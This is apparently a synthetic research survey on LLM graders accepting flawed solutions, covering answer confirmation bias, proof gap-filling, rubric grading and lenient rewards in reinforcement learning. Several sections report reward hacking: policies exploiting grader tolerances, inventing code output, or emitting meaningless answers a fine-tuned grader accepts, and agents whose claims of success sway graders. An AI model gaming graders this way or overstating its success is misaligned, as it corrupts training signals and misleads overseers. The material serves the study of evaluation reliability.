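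Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how a model reaches a verdict. A model can choose a mark for one reason and write down another, and some companies release only a summary of the reasoning. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini tended to use phrases such as "directly follows" when it wrongly accepted an altered step, and wrote that the step "does not follow" when it caught the alteration. These phrases may only restate the verdict.

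### Reading validity from a model's activations

To get closer to the cause, Sun and colleagues examined the activations of four open models, GPT-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it reads text. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether a solution's reasoning was valid. The probe used the activations at the last word of the solution, before the model began to write its evaluation.

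The researchers sorted the solutions by how each model had graded them, using a simpler prompt that asked only for "correct" or "incorrect". They kept three groups:

- **Group A:** sound solutions that the model accepted.
- **Group B:** flawed solutions that the model accepted, which are the cases where it was fooled.
- **Group C:** flawed solutions that the model rejected.

The probe trained on groups A and C reached about 89% accuracy on new examples from these groups for GPT-oss-20B. On group B, its accuracy fell below 50%, so it classified most of the fooled cases as valid. A second probe, also trained on examples from group B, still did little better than chance on that group.

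Another experiment probed the models at ten points as they wrote their evaluations. For GPT-oss-20B, the estimated probability that a solution was valid stayed near 1 for group A and near 0 for group C. For group B, it started around 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. Sun and colleagues conclude that the correct answer gradually overrides the model's representation of the faulty reasoning.

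A simpler explanation is that the probe could have learned to predict the model's own verdict instead of whether the reasoning is valid. It was trained on groups A and C, where the true label always matches the verdict, so a probe that predicted the verdict would necessarily fail on group B, where the two differ. The rising probability would then reflect the model reaching a verdict. When the researchers retrained the probe on random labels, its accuracy fell to chance, so the original probe had learned a real property from its labels. This check does not show whether that property was the verdict or the validity of the reasoning.

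For each flaw, the table compares how often each model rejected the flawed solutions with how often a probe trained on all three groups classified them as invalid.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: model / probe | Qwen3-4B: model / probe | Qwen3-235B: model / probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular argument | 93.7% / 97.3% | 88.3% / 95.8% | 100% / 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% / 66.4% | 63.0% / 68.0% | 73.2% / 78.0% |
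| Shuffled steps | 22.8% / 84.0% | 17.2% / 84.1% | 50.0% / 92.5% |
| Missing step | 41.1% / 56.9% | 13.7% / 65.5% | 37.5% / 70.0% |

The probe did about as well as the models on solutions with missing premises, which suggests that the models failed to detect the omission. It did far better than the models on solutions with shuffled steps. The models' activations contained enough information to identify most of these solutions, yet the models usually accepted them. Sun and colleagues see this as the internal counterpart of forced rationalisation, in which the model detects the flaw and excuses it.

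But the probe may have identified shuffled solutions only by their endings. A shuffled solution often ends with a calculation that does not produce the final answer, and the activations would contain that information whether or not the model treated the mismatch as a fault.

### Replacing the answer

A probe can only show that information is present. To test whether the answer affects the verdict, Sun and colleagues used patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with activations from another run. They applied it to solutions that had fooled the model:

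1. They copied the solution and raised its final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. An answer of 9 became 10.
2. They ran the model on this copy and saved its activations at the position of the answer.
3. They ran the model on the original solution, but replaced its activations at that position with the saved ones.
4. They let the model write its evaluation and recorded whether the verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

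For comparison, they also changed the number in the text, and they tried patching only the layer where the probe had worked best.

| Model | Answer changed in the text | All layers patched | One layer patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

Patching every layer reversed between 52% and 86% of the verdicts. The reasoning was identical in both versions, so the experiment shows that the answer influences the verdict. It also avoids the weakness of the wrong-answer control, whose solutions contain different kinds of error.

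If a model accepts a badly reasoned solution with a correct answer but rejects it once the answer is made wrong, that does not prove the correct answer stopped the model from noticing the bad reasoning. A wrong answer deserves rejection whatever the reasoning, so a careful grader would also change its verdict. To show that the correct answer hid the flaw, the researchers would need to count how often the model names the flaw once the answer is wrong.

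In Sun and colleagues' own example, however, GPT-oss-20B first accepted an empty, pompous simplification of an algebraic expression. After patching, it rejected the solution because one coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and the excerpt contains no criticism of the reasoning. Sun and colleagues still label this a strict rejection, so the rise in strict rejections after patching may include many cases where the model only noticed the wrong number.

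The same objection applies to the finding that verdicts changed at similar rates for all four kinds of flaw, with no statistically significant differences. The researchers take this as evidence that the failure requires a correct answer, whatever the flaw. But a grader that only checked the number would produce the same pattern, because it would ignore the flaw both before and after patching. That would still be a kind of answer confirmation bias, but a cruder one than detecting a flaw and then overriding it.

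The experiment also provides some evidence about near-miss numbers. When the researchers changed the answer in the text, the models still accepted between 13% and 50% of the solutions, even though both the reasoning and the answer were now wrong. In one example, the answer to a fundraising problem was changed from 9 hours to 10, and GPT-oss-20B still wrote that "the answer is correct". These rates would probably be lower for a typical grader, because they cover only solutions that had already fooled the model, and the models had no reference answer.

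### Whether a missing or shuffled step is an error

Models did worst on missing steps and shuffled steps, the flaws a reasonable person might forgive. Most teachers would guess that Henry's solution subtracted 15 from 40. Every calculation in Jake's solution is correct, and a reader can put the steps in order. If these flaws don't count as errors, a grader that accepts them isn't biased.

The choice greatly affects the scores. GPT-oss-20B's average detection rate in the table above is about 57%, weighted by the number of solutions of each kind. Counting only missing premises and circular arguments raises it to about 81%, and raises Qwen3-235B's average from about 66% to 87%.

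The instructions in the main test listed logical leaps as significant errors and gave an example of shuffled steps that deserved a 1. GPT-5.4 therefore had guidance on how to mark a solution like Jake's, but it gave full marks anyway. The shorter prompt for the four open models also included an instruction to reject logical gaps, but it did not mention the order of steps, which may partly explain those models' low scores on shuffled solutions.

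Formal verification is stricter than a teacher's grading. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes a solution that draws a conclusion without citing the rule it depends on. A formal verifier rejected the step, but model graders accepted it, presumably because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

In reinforcement learning, the written steps matter as evidence of how the policy found its answer. A language model writes from left to right, so if it uses Monday's total before calculating it, the total did not come from the written calculation. A solution that jumps from 40 to 25 could come from a policy that subtracted 15 without writing it down, or from one that remembered or guessed the answer. A grader that assumes the subtraction happened will reward both policies equally. This is a reason to treat gaps as errors when the reward should reflect reasoning, even if a teacher would overlook them.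 Sun and colleagues created their flaws deliberately, so their results don't show how often policies write such solutions.

### Whether training on answers causes the bias

Sun and colleagues attribute the bias to how developers train reasoning models. In their account, rewarding correct final answers teaches a model to produce and confirm an answer, but gives it little reason to examine someone else's argument. They say they did not test this hypothesis, and their results fit it only loosely. The early o1 did much worse than Claude Fable 5, so the bias has not grown steadily with newer models. Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may have found ways to improve how models evaluate reasoning.

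*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen models before and after post-training, the later stage of training that includes GRPO. Each model judged whether solutions were correct without seeing a reference answer. After post-training, models accepted more of their own wrong solutions but became better at judging solutions from other model families. This is mixed evidence that training on answers makes models worse at evaluation, since a general decline should have affected both abilities.

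Lu and colleagues found that graders are more likely to accept a wrong solution when it resembles what they would have written. This could make a policy's errors harder to catch if the grader belongs to the same model family. But the study checked only whether the final answer was right, not the reasoning, and GRPO is only one part of post-training.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, from a run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. At each checkpoint, they planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained probes to detect the errors from the model's activations. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random flawed example above a random sound one, where 0.5 is chance.

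The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training for errors made by adding 3 to a number in a calculation, and it was equally stable for the other two types of error. The probes were at chance in the model's input layer and improved in later layers, so they were probably not relying on superficial features of the text. The clearest change was at the final answer, where a probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93. The same kind of probe was close to chance at the intermediate steps.

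In this model, rewards for correct answers neither damaged nor improved the internal signal of an arithmetic error. That fits the milder form of the hypothesis, that such training doesn't teach evaluation, better than the idea that it destroys an existing ability. The evidence is limited, because the run raised the model's accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and Bangera and Gupta never asked the model to grade anything. A direct test would reward some copies of the same model for correct answers alone and others for valid steps as well, then have each copy grade the VAIR solutions.

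## How graders fill gaps in proofs and rubric answers

A grader can excuse a fault even when there is no correct final answer to sway it. A proof problem often states the result in advance and asks only for the argument, and a medical question may call for an explanation that has no single right wording. In such cases, the grader must decide whether the text contains everything it should. A language model can often fill in what is missing, and may grade the text as if the missing part were there.

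*LogicGraph* calls this tendency gap-filling bias. In its example, the missing rule was one of the problem's numbered premises. A grader that supplied it still reached a true conclusion, and only the written proof was at fault. Other gaps are worse because the missing step is false, so nothing can fill them.

### Proofs that look complete

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, built a grader for competition proofs and studied its mistakes. They collected 435 proofs that three reasoning models wrote for 145 problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts scored each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme, which lists the points that each part of the argument earns. The researchers' best grader, ProofGrader, gives OpenAI's o3 the proof, a reference solution and the experts' marking scheme,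 runs it five times, and combines the scores.

ProofGrader was not lenient overall. It scored 10.8% of the proofs (about 47) more than one point too high and 12.2% (about 53) more than one point too low.

The researchers read 50 solutions on which at least two of the five runs differed from the experts' score by two points or more. Some of the over-scored proofs looked complete, with the expected sections, lemmas and closing condition, but their central claim was false. One solution to a 2025 Asian Pacific olympiad problem had several correct steps, but an error in rewriting a key condition led to the conclusion that a range of values always satisfied it.

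In other cases, ProofGrader treated a fatal gap as a minor omission. DeepSeek-R1 based one argument on the claim that a certain function is never negative. The function does take negative values, so the argument fails, but ProofGrader often classed errors of this kind as missing justification and gave partial credit. Such a misclassification can change a score by several points. Under the marking scheme for one 2025 US olympiad problem, a proof with a minor gap loses one point, while a proof that stops about halfway can earn at most three of the seven.

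ProofGrader also gave too much credit for sophisticated methods. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument around a height function but never checked that the paths do not cross, which the proof requires. The paper does not report how often each pattern occurred.

The balance between generous and harsh errors depends heavily on the material the grader receives. The table shows how many points, out of seven, the average score from a single run was above or below the experts' average.

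| Grader | Proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 | +1.0 | +0.8 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |

Every grader scored proofs too high when it saw only the proof. Uncertainty could explain part of this. The experts gave about 2.4 points on average, so a grader that gave every proof the middle mark of 3.5 would average 1.1 points too high without being lenient. The excess is no larger than that for o3 and GPT-5, but more than twice as large for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o.

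Polished presentation, as well as uncertainty, helps explain the worst cases. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which o3's scores with and without the reference and marking scheme differed most, by at least four points. In 16 of them, a polished presentation hid a fundamental logical error. With the reference and marking scheme, o3 gave one proof from the 2022 Putnam competition one point because its central inequality fails for some values. Without them, o3 called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it all seven points.

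Even a grader asked only to look for gaps can miss them. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) had to discard incomplete solutions before comparing the style of the rest. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to confirm the final answer and then check that each step followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. On a sample of 200 solutions, this filter and the stronger GPT-5.4 gave different verdicts on 17, which the researchers settled by hand.

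The filter was right in 4 of the 17 cases. In 10, it accepted a solution that left out an important step, and in the other 3 it rejected a sound one. Most of the 10 used a technique that could plausibly have led to a complete proof, and a knowledgeable reader fills gaps most easily in such solutions. All 10 had the right final answer, so answer confirmation bias may have contributed. The disputes exclude any omission that both models overlooked, so 10 is a minimum for the sample.

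### Answers from stronger models

If graders can mistake form for substance, more capable writers should fool them more easily. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, showed graders two answers to the same mathematics problem and asked whether both, neither or only one was correct. The most informative cases had one right answer and one wrong answer.

The graders did well when the generally better model had given the right answer, with Llama 3.1 70B sometimes coming close to 100% accuracy, but their accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker model was right. The researchers suspect that better models write more convincingly. They support this by showing that simple features of the text, such as patterns in the order of nouns and verbs, could predict 70% to 75% of the graders' verdicts.

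That prediction does not prove that the graders judged by style. Style helps identify the model that wrote an answer, and better models are right more often, so style would also predict some verdicts of a grader that looked only at the mathematics. Another possible explanation is that the grader solves the problem itself and makes the same mistake as the stronger model. The graders were open models from 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

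The effect of having a related model grade a proof is less consistent. In Ma and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.4 points too high on average, even with the reference and marking scheme, but o3 scored its own 0.4 points too low.

### Rubrics

For questions that have no checkable answer, developers often grade with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. A grader decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria met, weighted by importance. Splitting the judgement should make the grade depend less on the grader's general impression, but the grader can still fill gaps in the answer when judging each criterion.

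For *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. In each field, they trained it once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers. The researchers counted credit given by the training grader as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

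They found 53,447 wrong credits over the four runs and sorted them by what the grader had failed to require.

| Type of failure | What the grader accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met criterion | One part of a requirement with several parts | 32.9% |
| | Fewer items than the criterion asks for | 3.1% |
| Content not stated | A claim that the answer only implies | 17.9% |
| | A claim without the required reason or qualification | 16.6% |
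| Imprecise match | A related concept in place of the required one | 8.3% |
| | Any treatment of the same topic | 21.1% |

One rubric, for instance, requires the answer to say that plasma volume rises more than red-cell mass in pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood. An answer that gives the first fact but omits the dilution only partly meets the criterion. A grader might still credit the answer for inferred content, because the dilution follows from the first fact. An answer that says only that blood volume rises is on the right topic but does not make the required claim.

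The grading prompt already required the grader to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it, with an exception for lists of examples. The grader therefore failed to follow an explicit instruction when it accepted partly met criteria.

The categories are less certain than the counts. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each case of wrongly given credit, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses. The prompt required GPT-5.4 to name the structural requirement that the grader had failed to enforce and to leave out the subject matter, so it would probably have given a structural diagnosis even when the grader had only misread the answer.

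### Wrong credits during training

To follow the errors over time, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart on a fixed set of 300 questions per field. They looked only at criteria that the grader credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one, since these show what the policy appears to have just learned. Their measure is

$$\text{wrongly credited share} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

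| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the apparent progress between checkpoints was therefore wrong by the panel's standard. Repeat runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points, so the effect was not limited to small policies.

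The share may be rising because the policy is triggering more of the grader's errors, or because it is making fewer real improvements, which leaves errors as a larger part of what is new. Both seem to have happened. The weak grader's rewards kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the score of the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then slipped to 0.28 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader finished at 0.32.

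The mix of failures hardly changed during training and was similar in both fields and for both graders, although the weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these failures are general weaknesses of rubric grading rather than quirks of one model. The policy produced more of the kinds of answers that the grader had accepted from the start.

The results for the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret because the panel also makes mistakes. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did (80.2 on a 100-point agreement measure, against 79.7 to 80.9). The panel may therefore have been too strict in some of the cases where it judged that GPT-OSS-120B had wrongly given credit. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, so the difference between the two graders is better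 supported than the exact share of wrong credits for GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs.

Accurate grading does not make up for a poor rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of some content, and the trained policy's answers had become longer and contained more false claims. This is a fault in the reward's design, and a grader can reproduce it by applying the rubric faithfully, without filling any gap.

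### Agents that report success

Gap-filling also affects graders that judge actions, such as those of computer-using agents. These agents are models that operate a web browser, phone or desktop by clicking and typing. The grader decides from a record of the attempt whether the agent completed the task.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as graders on 1,019 such records, each of which three people had labelled independently. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one for the strongest graders. Failed attempts made up 57% of the records, so the ratio would be only 1.3 to one if graders misjudged failed and successful attempts at the same rate. In two-thirds of all errors, the grader accepted an incomplete task as complete.

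The graders behind this average differed widely. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted more than half of the failed attempts, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 11% of them and rejected 9% of the successful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more likely to reject a successful attempt (19%) than to accept a failed one (13%).

The researchers attribute the leniency to the agent's account of what it did. Graders saw the last five screenshots, the agent's written reasoning and a list of its actions. Choosing different screenshots changed 5% to 7% of the verdicts, no more than rerunning the same grader with some randomness. Removing all the text changed 22.7%. The researchers argue that a grader this dependent on the text will accept an agent's final claim of success.

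The experiment supports only part of that explanation. Removing the text also lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so the text helped the graders more than it misled them. Removing the reasoning but keeping the list of actions lowered it by only 1.8 points, which suggests much of the useful information was in the actions. A more direct test would delete the closing claim of success from failed attempts and count how many the graders still accepted.

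### Graders that demand too much

Every proof leaves some steps to the reader, so a grader that filled no gaps would reject most ordinary mathematics. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on 888 model-written proofs of university-level results. Experts had labelled each proof, separating fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix.

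GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 95 valid proofs. It rejected 94 of these because it was too strict, treating conventional omissions, equivalent formulations or harmless choices of notation as real errors. Intern-S2-Preview, a smaller open model, rejected 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones, compared with 112 for GPT-5.5.

| Grader | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs rejected |
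|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 26.7% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.0% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.3% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% |

Even GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted proofs slightly more often than it wrongly rejected them, and every other model in the study also erred more often by accepting. These error rates are probably higher than they would be for typical proofs, because the researchers had removed proofs that were easy to judge.

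The table also shows that a grader's performance on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the most balanced graders of computer use, but here it accepted most of the invalid proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in the rubric experiments, was one of the most lenient here.

ProofGrader sometimes graded proofs too harshly. It sometimes marked down a correct proof because the model had first tried and abandoned a wrong approach, and sometimes penalized the same flaw twice. In a solution to a 2023 US olympiad problem, o3 mislabelled a point in an otherwise valid argument, and ProofGrader treated everything that depended on that point as unproved.

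### Missing, excusing and reading charitably

When a grader accepts a text with a gap, the recorded verdict is the same whether the grader missed the gap, excused it, or reasonably took the writer to mean the right thing.

Graders probably accepted many of the proofs that only looked complete because they missed the error, rather than noticing it and excusing it. They can also miss the error in a proof they correctly reject. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' benchmark, but for only 55.1% was the rejection accompanied by an explanation that agreed well enough with the experts' account of the error. For the other proofs it rejected, its reason was wrong or incomplete.

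A grader must detect something wrong before it can excuse an error, as in the forced rationalisations of the VAIR study. ProofGrader came close to this when it described a false claim as a missing justification. It detected that the claim lacked support, but not that the claim was impossible to support. The main evidence for distinguishing an excuse from an oversight is the grader's written explanation, although that explanation is imperfect.

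Charitable reading is often correct. The experts who marked o3's solution with the mislabelled point could see which point was intended, and ProofGrader was wrong not to make the same correction. A grader is excusing an error when the missing step cannot be supplied, such as a proof that a function is never negative when it sometimes is.

The rubric categories do not show why a grader credited inferred content. The grader may have missed the omission, detected it and gave credit anyway, or read an ambiguous sentence generously, so the 17.9% in the inferred-content category is not a measure of rationalisation.

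When a gap is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly fatal, the verdict depends on a written convention. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts, required its judges to forgive a skipped step that follows with little reasoning or work. They had to fail a proof if it left out heavy algebra, even if it described the method, or if it called a step trivial when the reason was not immediately obvious. The models had been told not to skip steps, so judges were to assume that a model that skipped one could not derive it.

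## What lenient grading does to reinforcement learning

A lenient grader changes the policy by changing the advantages. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a question: one exact, three near misses and four far off. Under strict grading, only the exact answer earns a reward, so the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. If the grader also accepts the near misses, half the answers earn a reward, and the average and standard deviation both rise to 0.5.

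| Grading | Exact answer | Near misses | Far-off answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Near misses accepted | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Later in training, every answer accepted | 0 | 0 | none left |

Accepting the near misses raises their advantage from −0.38 to +1, the same as the exact answer's. Together, the three near misses receive three-quarters of the group's positive advantage. The update still reinforces the exact answer, but no more than it reinforces each near miss.

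Far-off answers receive a larger penalty under lenient grading than under strict grading, so the policy can learn quickly at first to avoid large errors. As more answers fall within the tolerance, fewer groups produce an update. If 95% of the policy's answers are within it, about two-thirds of groups of eight contain no rejected answer and produce no update, however many of the answers are wrong.

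### A perfect checker with a tolerance added

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this at ETH Zurich with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose exact answers a program can compute. They mainly trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% correct and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect checker. Training used a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, each with 64 new questions and four answers per question.

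The researchers then built errors into the perfect checker. Random errors reversed a fixed share of the verdicts on wrong answers, or on correct ones, regardless of what the answers looked like. Systematic errors depended on a property of the answer, so the policy could learn to trigger or avoid them. In one systematic error, the checker accepted any wrong answer with a relative error below 0.1, or below 1 in a separate run. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, the 0.1 limit allows answers from roughly 71.7 to 87.6, and the limit of 1 allows anything between 0 and about 159.

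The table shows how often each trained policy was right on 500 new sums.

| Errors in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts relative errors below 0.1 | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts relative errors below 1 | 66.9% | 50.8% |

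Random grading errors mostly slowed learning. If a checker accepts half the wrong answers at random, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.5 on average. The difference is smaller than it should be, but it still favors correct answers. If a checker instead accepts any number within a tolerance, an exact answer and a near miss earn the same reward, and longer training cannot create a difference.

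However, random errors can be harmful. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by less than four points, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed.

With the tolerance, the false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. The checker's rule had not changed, but the policy had changed so that almost all its remaining wrong answers were near misses. Almost every answer then earned a reward, and the true reward stalled. Egashira and colleagues call this a plateau. They distinguish it from a delay, where the policy eventually catches up, and a collapse, where it gets worse.

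OLMo3-7B also seems to have learned to give near misses on some sums that it could sometimes solve before. Before training, it solved 75.8% of the test sums at least once in 16 attempts. That share fell to 70.4% after training with the 0.1 tolerance, but rose to 96.2% after training with the perfect checker.

Making the tolerance ten times tighter improved accuracy by only two to four points. Even the tighter limit is much looser than the 2.1% difference between 14.0 and 14.3, so these two runs do not show what a small tolerance does. A third policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, gives some indication. It got worse at every tolerance the researchers tried except 0.0001 (0.01%), where it plateaued.

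Egashira and colleagues suggest that this model could already produce nearly correct answers, so rewarding them provided little training signal for improvement. That explains a stall in accuracy better than a decline. In one of the other runs, which used a different training algorithm, accuracy also slipped after about step 200 as the policy produced more near misses, so accuracy may fall even after it levels off.

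The main results held across three random seeds and for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. The effects were milder when the checker applied its tolerance only some of the time. Model graders can be similarly inconsistent about near misses, as they were in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study. If a grader accepts a near miss half the time, an exact answer still earns more on average.

Systematically rejecting correct answers did less damage than the tolerance. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved, though later than usual.

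### Tolerance on one side

The researchers next had the checker accept near misses only above the correct answer, or only below it, which halved the range of accepted errors. This checker accepted fewer wrong answers than the symmetric one, but training with it produced less accurate policies, especially for OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided reward pushed the policy towards overestimating or underestimating.

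A checker that accepts errors in only one direction could train a policy to give wrong answers. Suppose the correct answer is 100, and the policy's answers all fall within 4 of some central value. If the checker accepts 90 to 110, a policy centred on 100 has every answer accepted and gains nothing by moving. If the checker accepts only 100 to 110, the same policy loses about half its rewards. It can recover them all by moving its centre to 105, but then none of its answers is correct.

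A symmetric tolerance gives a model no reward for improving answers that are already within it, while a one-sided tolerance can reward the model for biasing its answers in the accepted direction. Comparing the checkers' false-positive rates before training would not reveal this danger, because the one-sided checker starts with the lower rate.

### Conditional advantage

Other checkers in the study accepted any answer that contained a particular word, to simulate graders that respond to superficial features. When the word was a polite opening, the policies put it in front of mostly sound solutions, and accuracy plateaued at 64.3% for Qwen and 54.3% for OLMo. With another word, the policies learned to write computer code and invent its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6% for Qwen and 2.0% for OLMo.

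To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a property *t*:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here *S*ₜ is the set of answers that have the property, and *A*\*ᵢ is the advantage that answer *i* would have under a perfect grader. The conditional advantage is positive if answers with the property tend to be better than the others in their groups, and negative if they tend to be worse.

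In the group of eight answers, the exact answer and the three near misses lie within the tolerance. The conditional advantage of lying within the tolerance is (2.65 − 3 × 0.38) / 4, or about +0.38. Rewarding this property still favours better-than-average answers, which fits the plateau in the tolerance runs.

The researchers tested the idea in 51 further runs of OLMo3-7B, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing a different three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in between 5% and 15% of the untrained policy's answers. Four runs show the pattern:

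| Conditional advantage of the phrase | Share of answers containing it before training | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage became more common along with correct reasoning and led to a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first. Those with a negative advantage caused a collapse if they were common at first, but faded if they were rare, because correct answers without the phrase earned the same reward and became more frequent. Single words followed this pattern less consistently.

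### Alternating with a perfect grader

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect checker on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. For the errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to make training slower instead of leaving it stuck. For the word that had caused a collapse, using the perfect checker on every tenth step only slowed the decline, and they had to use it on every second step to prevent the decline.

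The difference comes from the advantages. Once a faulty checker accepts every answer, the advantages on its steps are zero and the policy doesn't update, so the occasional steps graded by a perfect checker determine what the policy learns. Before that point, a faulty checker that rewards a harmful habit reinforces it, and corrections are too rare to offset this.

In most of these runs the false-positive rate still rose to 1. The policy kept the rewarded behavior and combined it with correct reasoning, so any wrong answers it gave would have passed the faulty checker. The experiment depended on a grader that made no mistakes, so it doesn't show how much a better but imperfect grader would help.

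### A grader that was accurate only on fixed data

The arithmetic study used a simple rule to create the tolerance, but Huang and colleagues trained policies with real model graders. They first measured the graders' precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) and recall (the share of correct answers that the grader accepts). They mainly compared a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a version they had fine-tuned on about 20,000 examples of grading. Each model reviewed only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected.

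On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the model's average precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. Most answers never reach the model, so the combined systems differed much less. On the problems used for the main training runs, replacing the original model with the fine-tuned one changed the combined system's precision from 98.6% to 98.3% and its recall from 96.8% to 97.3%.

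Training Qwen2.5-7B with the original model as the second grader gave an average of 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. With the fine-tuned grader, the best checkpoint reached 55.6%, and the policy's accuracy collapsed near step 450. The training reward jumped at that point, but the true reward fell steeply as estimated by GPT-4o, which graded answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.

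The policy had begun to give answers that were just a single symbol or a long run of meaningless text, and the fine-tuned grader accepted them. The same thing happened on a harder set of mathematics problems at around step 400, and on general science questions at around step 200. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the policy trained with the fine-tuned grader scored 35.9%, compared with 41.4% for the policy trained with the rules alone and 36.4% for the untrained model.

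The fixed data had not revealed this weakness because it contained real attempts by capable models, and the grader's 98% precision applies only to answers like those. Unlike near misses, which take some calculation, the exploits are meaningless answers that take none. Rewarding them teaches the policy to stop solving the problem, so, given the arithmetic experiments, we would expect a collapse.

The original DeepSeek model had similar weaknesses. In six categories of deliberately meaningless or manipulative answers, it accepted between 5% and 26% of answers, but the policy never exploited these weaknesses during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find them. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that training can reinforce a flawed answer only if the policy produces it and the grader rewards it.

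### Whether discriminative graders are safer

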